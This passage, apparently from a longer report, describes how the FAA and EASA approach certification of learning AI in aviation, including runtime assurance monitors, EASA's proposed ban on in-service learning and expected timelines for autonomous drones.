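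The FAA calls safety methods for AI that keeps learning in operation "a lower priority" and expected in 2024 that they would remain at an early research stage for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods might be possible within three to five years for safety-critical AI that is fixed after training. Experience with small uncrewed aircraft could come sooner, because the FAA accepts more risk for them than for passenger flights and considers them ideal for early projects.

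The roadmap includes runtime assurance as a research topic. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a system's output and a backup takes over if necessary, as in the safety filters described earlier. The FAA wants to know how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why designers don't use it all the time if it is. A delivery drone can't use a backup that hovers or circles all the time, because it would never deliver the parcel. It is harder to say how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, because that depends on the assumptions it makes about dynamics and limits.

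The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more explicit about learning in service. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that under this proposal, continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" (*Navigating the Runway*). Developers would have to train offline and introduce each update through a documented change process. They would also monitor the system in service to detect problems, but the system could not use the results to retrain itself. EASA described this as its position "at this stage", and the proposal is not yet law.

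EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. It leaves reinforcement learning, even with frozen policies, for a later edition. For supervised learning, EASA planned at first to exclude components at the two strictest levels of safety assurance.

The later edition, Proposed Issue 03, appeared on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Guidance on reinforcement learning need not allow a system to keep learning in service, because a developer can train a policy in simulation and freeze it before certification. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described both this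 edition and the November document as proposals.

The drone applications EASA has highlighted so far are also more modest than learned flight control. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (November 2025) lists detecting obstacles on a delivery pad, detecting and avoiding other traffic, and managing conflicts between drones in shared airspace. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that act on their own decisions under human oversight before 2035. He gave 2050 as the expected date for systems whose decisions a human cannot override.
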